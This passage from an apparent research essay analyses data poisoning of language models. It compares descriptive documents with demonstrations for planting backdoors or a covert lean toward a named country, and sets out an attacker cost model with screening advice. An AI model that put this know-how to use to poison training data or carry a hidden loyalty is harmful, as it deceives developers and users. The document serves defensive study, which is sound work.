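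In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, descriptions worked far better than demonstrations. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with descriptions and 3.2% with demonstrations. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 0.1%. Even 100 million tokens of demonstrations fell far short of 92.7%, so at that level it took less than one token of description to match one token of demonstration, whereas it took about 310 tokens in the 12B Dispatch comparison.

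The training stage may explain much of this reversal. The Dispatch demonstrations came last in training, whereas Hu and colleagues put theirs into pretraining, in chat formats that differed from the one the agent later learned, and followed with clean post-training. They suggest that post-training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it corrects a belief about what to do. The behavior they studied was also a fixed command, which is easier to state in full than a slight lean toward Veldania.

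In single runs, 250 descriptive documents had no effect at any model size. These documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so together they contained only an eighth as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Even 2,500 descriptive documents, with slightly more text than Souly's 250, produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model.

The comparison is still imperfect, because Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor before any post-training. The runs by Hu and colleagues also don't show whether the number of descriptions needed stays constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rates for the small, medium and large models were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. That looks more like noise than a trend, since three repeats of the largest model at the full dose ranged from 4% to 20%.

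Other evidence favors examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a protective method that uses documents to tie bad behavior to a special mode, so that the behavior stays out of normal use. Documents containing examples of the behavior protected the model better than purely descriptive ones, but the set with examples was nearly twice as large, at 262 million tokens against 140 million.

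Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the published test closest to the Veldania lean, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned pretraining data with short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured which company the model preferred.

| Share of poison, model with 1.3 billion parameters | Shift before chat training | Shift after chat training |
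|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The smallest dose was about half a million tokens, close to the amount that made the models in Souly's experiment produce gibberish. Here it left a shift of about two points after chat training, and a hundred times as much poison left no larger a shift. The poison consisted of questions with biased answers, so the experiment doesn't show what descriptions of a biased assistant would do.

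The share of poison does matter for a different kind of harm, which is that the model gets worse at predicting clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage and found that it grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. This is consistent with the near-constant count, because a backdoor can work without making the model noticeably worse at anything else.

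### A cost model

Let *c*_D be the cost of getting one description into the training data and *c*_M the cost of getting one demonstration in. The total cost of an attack is

*C* = *c*_D × *d* + *c*_M × *m*,

and the defender wants to know the smallest *C* for which E(*d*, *m*) reaches some harmful level *e*.

Both prices are per item that reaches training, which can cost far more than a single attempt. If an attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, each item that gets through costs *a*/*p* on average. Graf and colleagues estimate *p* at about 0.13% for one way of adding text to web pages, after crawling and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 items into training takes about 190,000 attempts. They simulated the process with one public set of filters, so *p* could be quite different for a commercial developer.

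Under Loewe additivity, the cheapest attack never needs both kinds of text. Suppose descriptions supply a fraction *s* of the required effect, in the sense that *d* = *s* × D(*e*) and *m* = (1 − *s*) × M(*e*). The cost is then

*C* = *s* × *c*_D × D(*e*) + (1 − *s*) × *c*_M × M(*e*).

This is a weighted average of the cost of using only descriptions and the cost of using only demonstrations, so it can't be lower than both. Descriptions are the cheaper choice when *c*_D × D(*e*) is less than *c*_M × M(*e*), which is the same as

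R(*e*) < *c*_M / *c*_D.

Descriptions cost an attacker less than demonstrations if the exchange rate, meaning the number of descriptions needed to match the effect of one demonstration, is lower than the price of a demonstration divided by the price of a description.

If descriptions and demonstrations are superadditive, a mixture needs smaller doses than Loewe's rule predicts, so it can cost an attacker less than either kind alone. The term α in the equation proposed for analyzing the grid experiment measures this interaction. With α = 1, the best mixture costs a third less than either kind alone if the two cost the same. If one kind alone costs twice as much as the other, the best mixture saves 15% compared with the cheaper kind, and if it costs ten times as much, only about 3%. Superadditivity therefore matters most to a defender when the two kinds of data cost about the same to use alone.

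Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, although their work doesn't involve descriptions. They poisoned the chat examples used for fine-tuning, the data used later to teach the model which answers people prefer, or both. In a small Qwen model, poisoning up to 4% of the relevant chat examples had no effect once the model had trained on clean preference data. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the chat examples and 1% of the preference data raised it to 100%.

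Sanderson and colleagues call this result additive, but it is superadditive under Loewe's rule. The chat poison had no effect alone, so under that rule the mixture should have only the effect of poisoning 1% of the preference data. It is less certain that the mixture is also cheaper, because the two datasets differ in size and their items may have different prices. Poisoning 0.5% of the chat data and 1% of the preference data doesn't take the same number of items as poisoning 1.5% of the preference data.

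### How the cheaper route reverses

The exchange rates derived earlier from Dispatch and from the email test of Li and colleagues give opposite answers about whether descriptions or demonstrations are cheaper for an attacker. With invented prices of 1 dollar to get 1,000 tokens of description into training and 50 dollars to get one demonstration in, 50 dollars buys either one demonstration or 50,000 tokens of description. Descriptions are then cheaper if the exchange rate is below 50,000 tokens per demonstration.

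| | Dispatch, Gemma 3 12B | Email agent, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of description per demonstration | about 305,000 | 530–840 |
| Documents | 50 million tokens | 41 million tokens |
| Cost of the documents | 50,000 dollars | 41,000 dollars |
| Demonstrations with the same effect | 164 | 49,000–78,000 |
| Cost of the demonstrations | 8,200 dollars | 2.4–3.9 million dollars |
| Cheaper route | demonstrations | descriptions |

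The documents cost about the same in both cases, but the demonstrations cost roughly 300 to 500 times as much in the email case as in the Dispatch case. A defender who used the Dispatch rate would mostly protect the chat data, while one who used the email rate would worry about data from the web.

These conclusions hold under some other assumptions. The Dispatch model saw each document four times, so an attacker who paid only once per document would spend $12,500, still more than $8,200. If each attempt to place a 1,000-token document cost one cent and 0.13% of attempts succeeded, each document that got through would cost about $7.70. The documents in the email test would then cost about $315,000, still far less than the demonstrations.

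But the email rate is probably too favorable to an attacker, because it applies to documents added to many demonstrations of the same behavior. A developer's chat data might well contain thousands of examples of the good conduct Li and colleagues wanted to teach, but it is unlikely to contain thousands of examples of favoring Veldania.

Dispatch also shows that a mixture can be superadditive and still not be worth buying. The 50 million tokens of documents had the effect of roughly 680 demonstrations in the mixture, compared with 164 on their own. At 50 dollars each, 680 demonstrations cost 34,000 dollars, which is less than the 50,000 that the documents cost. The mixture would be cheaper than reaching the same effect with demonstrations alone if the documents cost less than 68 cents per 1,000 tokens. Documents on their own would be cheaper than the demonstrations they replace only below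 about 16 cents.

### Access, filtering and later training

An outside attacker can usually add examples only to the pretraining data, not to the chat data. For that attacker, the relevant exchange rate is between descriptions and demonstrations that both go into pretraining. Hu and colleagues provide direct evidence on this for one backdoor, and it strongly favors descriptions. The Dispatch rate is instead relevant to how much an attacker would gain by recruiting an insider.

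Recruiting an insider also has a fixed cost, which includes the risk of exposure. In the Dispatch example, demonstrations are $41,800 cheaper than documents. If recruiting an insider costs more than that, documents become cheaper even at 305,000 tokens per demonstration. Fixed costs also make mixtures less attractive, because an attacker who uses both routes has to pay for access to both.

Filters raise an attacker's cost per item, but they may not affect poison much more than other text. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with simulated poison got through filtering, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with ordinary text. The filters screen for low quality, and they probably removed most of the poison for the same reasons they removed ordinary text.

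Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the more unnatural kinds of poison but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change what a model believes. This suggests rewriting is a weaker defense against descriptions than against the gibberish strings in the best-known backdoor experiments, although the study did not include descriptions of an AI.

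Later training can raise the attacker's cost much more. If only a fraction of the effect survives, the attacker has to produce a larger effect at the start, and the curve may level off before reaching it. In the two largest models that Graf and colleagues tested, chat training left less than 15% of the preference shift produced by the highest dose. For a final shift of 10 points, the poison would therefore have to produce a shift of at least 67 points before chat training, but the largest they saw in any model was 21. At those rates, no number of such items would be enough.

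Souly and colleagues also found that clean training could weaken their backdoors. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of correct behavior cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model they had poisoned during pretraining.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite. In their largest model, descriptions with the more effective trigger succeeded an average of 30% of the time after pretraining and 92% after fine-tuning on clean chats. Fine-tuning taught the model the format in which it could act on what it had learned. The final rate also rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect.

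The difference between a fixed command and a mild preference, the difference between descriptions and question-and-answer pairs, or both may explain this. Neither team tested a description of a biased assistant, so using either trend to predict the cost of a covert loyalty in a much larger model would be risky. If Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about pretraining poison are justified, D(*e*) is infinite for a sophisticated loyalty, however cheap the documents are.

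### What to screen first

If a filter removes a fraction *q* of one kind of poison, an attack by that route costs 1/(1 − *q*) times as much, so removing 90% makes it ten times as expensive. If the two kinds don't interact, an attacker can simply use the cheaper route, and more screening of the other one doesn't raise the cost of an attack. At the invented Dispatch prices, demonstrations are cheaper, so a defender should screen the chat data first. Once a filter catches about 84% of poisoned demonstrations, documents become the cheaper route and should be screened too. In the email example, documents are cheaper, so a defender should start with them and would have to catch about 98% before demonstrations became the cheaper route.

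Since nobody knows which rate applies to a covert lean, estimates should give a lot of weight to how easily the data can be screened. Chat data is much easier to screen than web data. Suppose each dataset contains 250 poisoned items, and a screening model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one clean item in 1,000. In a chat dataset of 100,000 items, it would flag about 325, of which 225 would be poisoned. In a web corpus of 100 million documents, it would flag about 100,000, of which only one in 445 would be poisoned.

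Lamerton and Roger tried this kind of screening on their own chat data. They had a small Claude model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. With 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. With about 3%, one of three was. These results are enough to prompt an investigation, but they depend on poison being common. At the shares in Souly's experiment, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison, so a developer would have to screen everything.

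Filtering the web corpus by subject first could make that practical. If one document in 1,000 discusses how AI assistants behave, a quick first pass would cut 100 million documents to 100,000, and a more accurate model could check those. This would miss poison that changes a model without mentioning AI, but it is a reasonable first step against descriptions of a named assistant such as Tessel. Planted chat transcripts are easier to find because they have a recognizable format, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that searching for them would catch only the less effective kind of poison. They recommend giving more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous web text.

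If descriptions and demonstrations are superadditive, a developer can't set a safe limit for each dataset separately. An amount of poison that has no effect in a test of one stage may have one when another stage is also poisoned, as Sanderson and colleagues found. The developer therefore needs to test the model after all stages of training. An outside attacker might also benefit from the developer's own demonstrations. The Dispatch documents changed the model's choices only after it had trained on ambiguous demonstrations. If such demonstrations are already in the chat data, an attacker doesn't need to add them.

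Developers can also use their control of the chat data to weaken the effect of documents, as the contrary demonstrations in Dispatch showed. Adding a few hundred even-handed answers to policy questions might counteract documents about a lean toward Veldania, even if the developer never finds those documents. But the developer has to guess which behaviors to cover, and contrary demonstrations were much less effective against documents in the email test.
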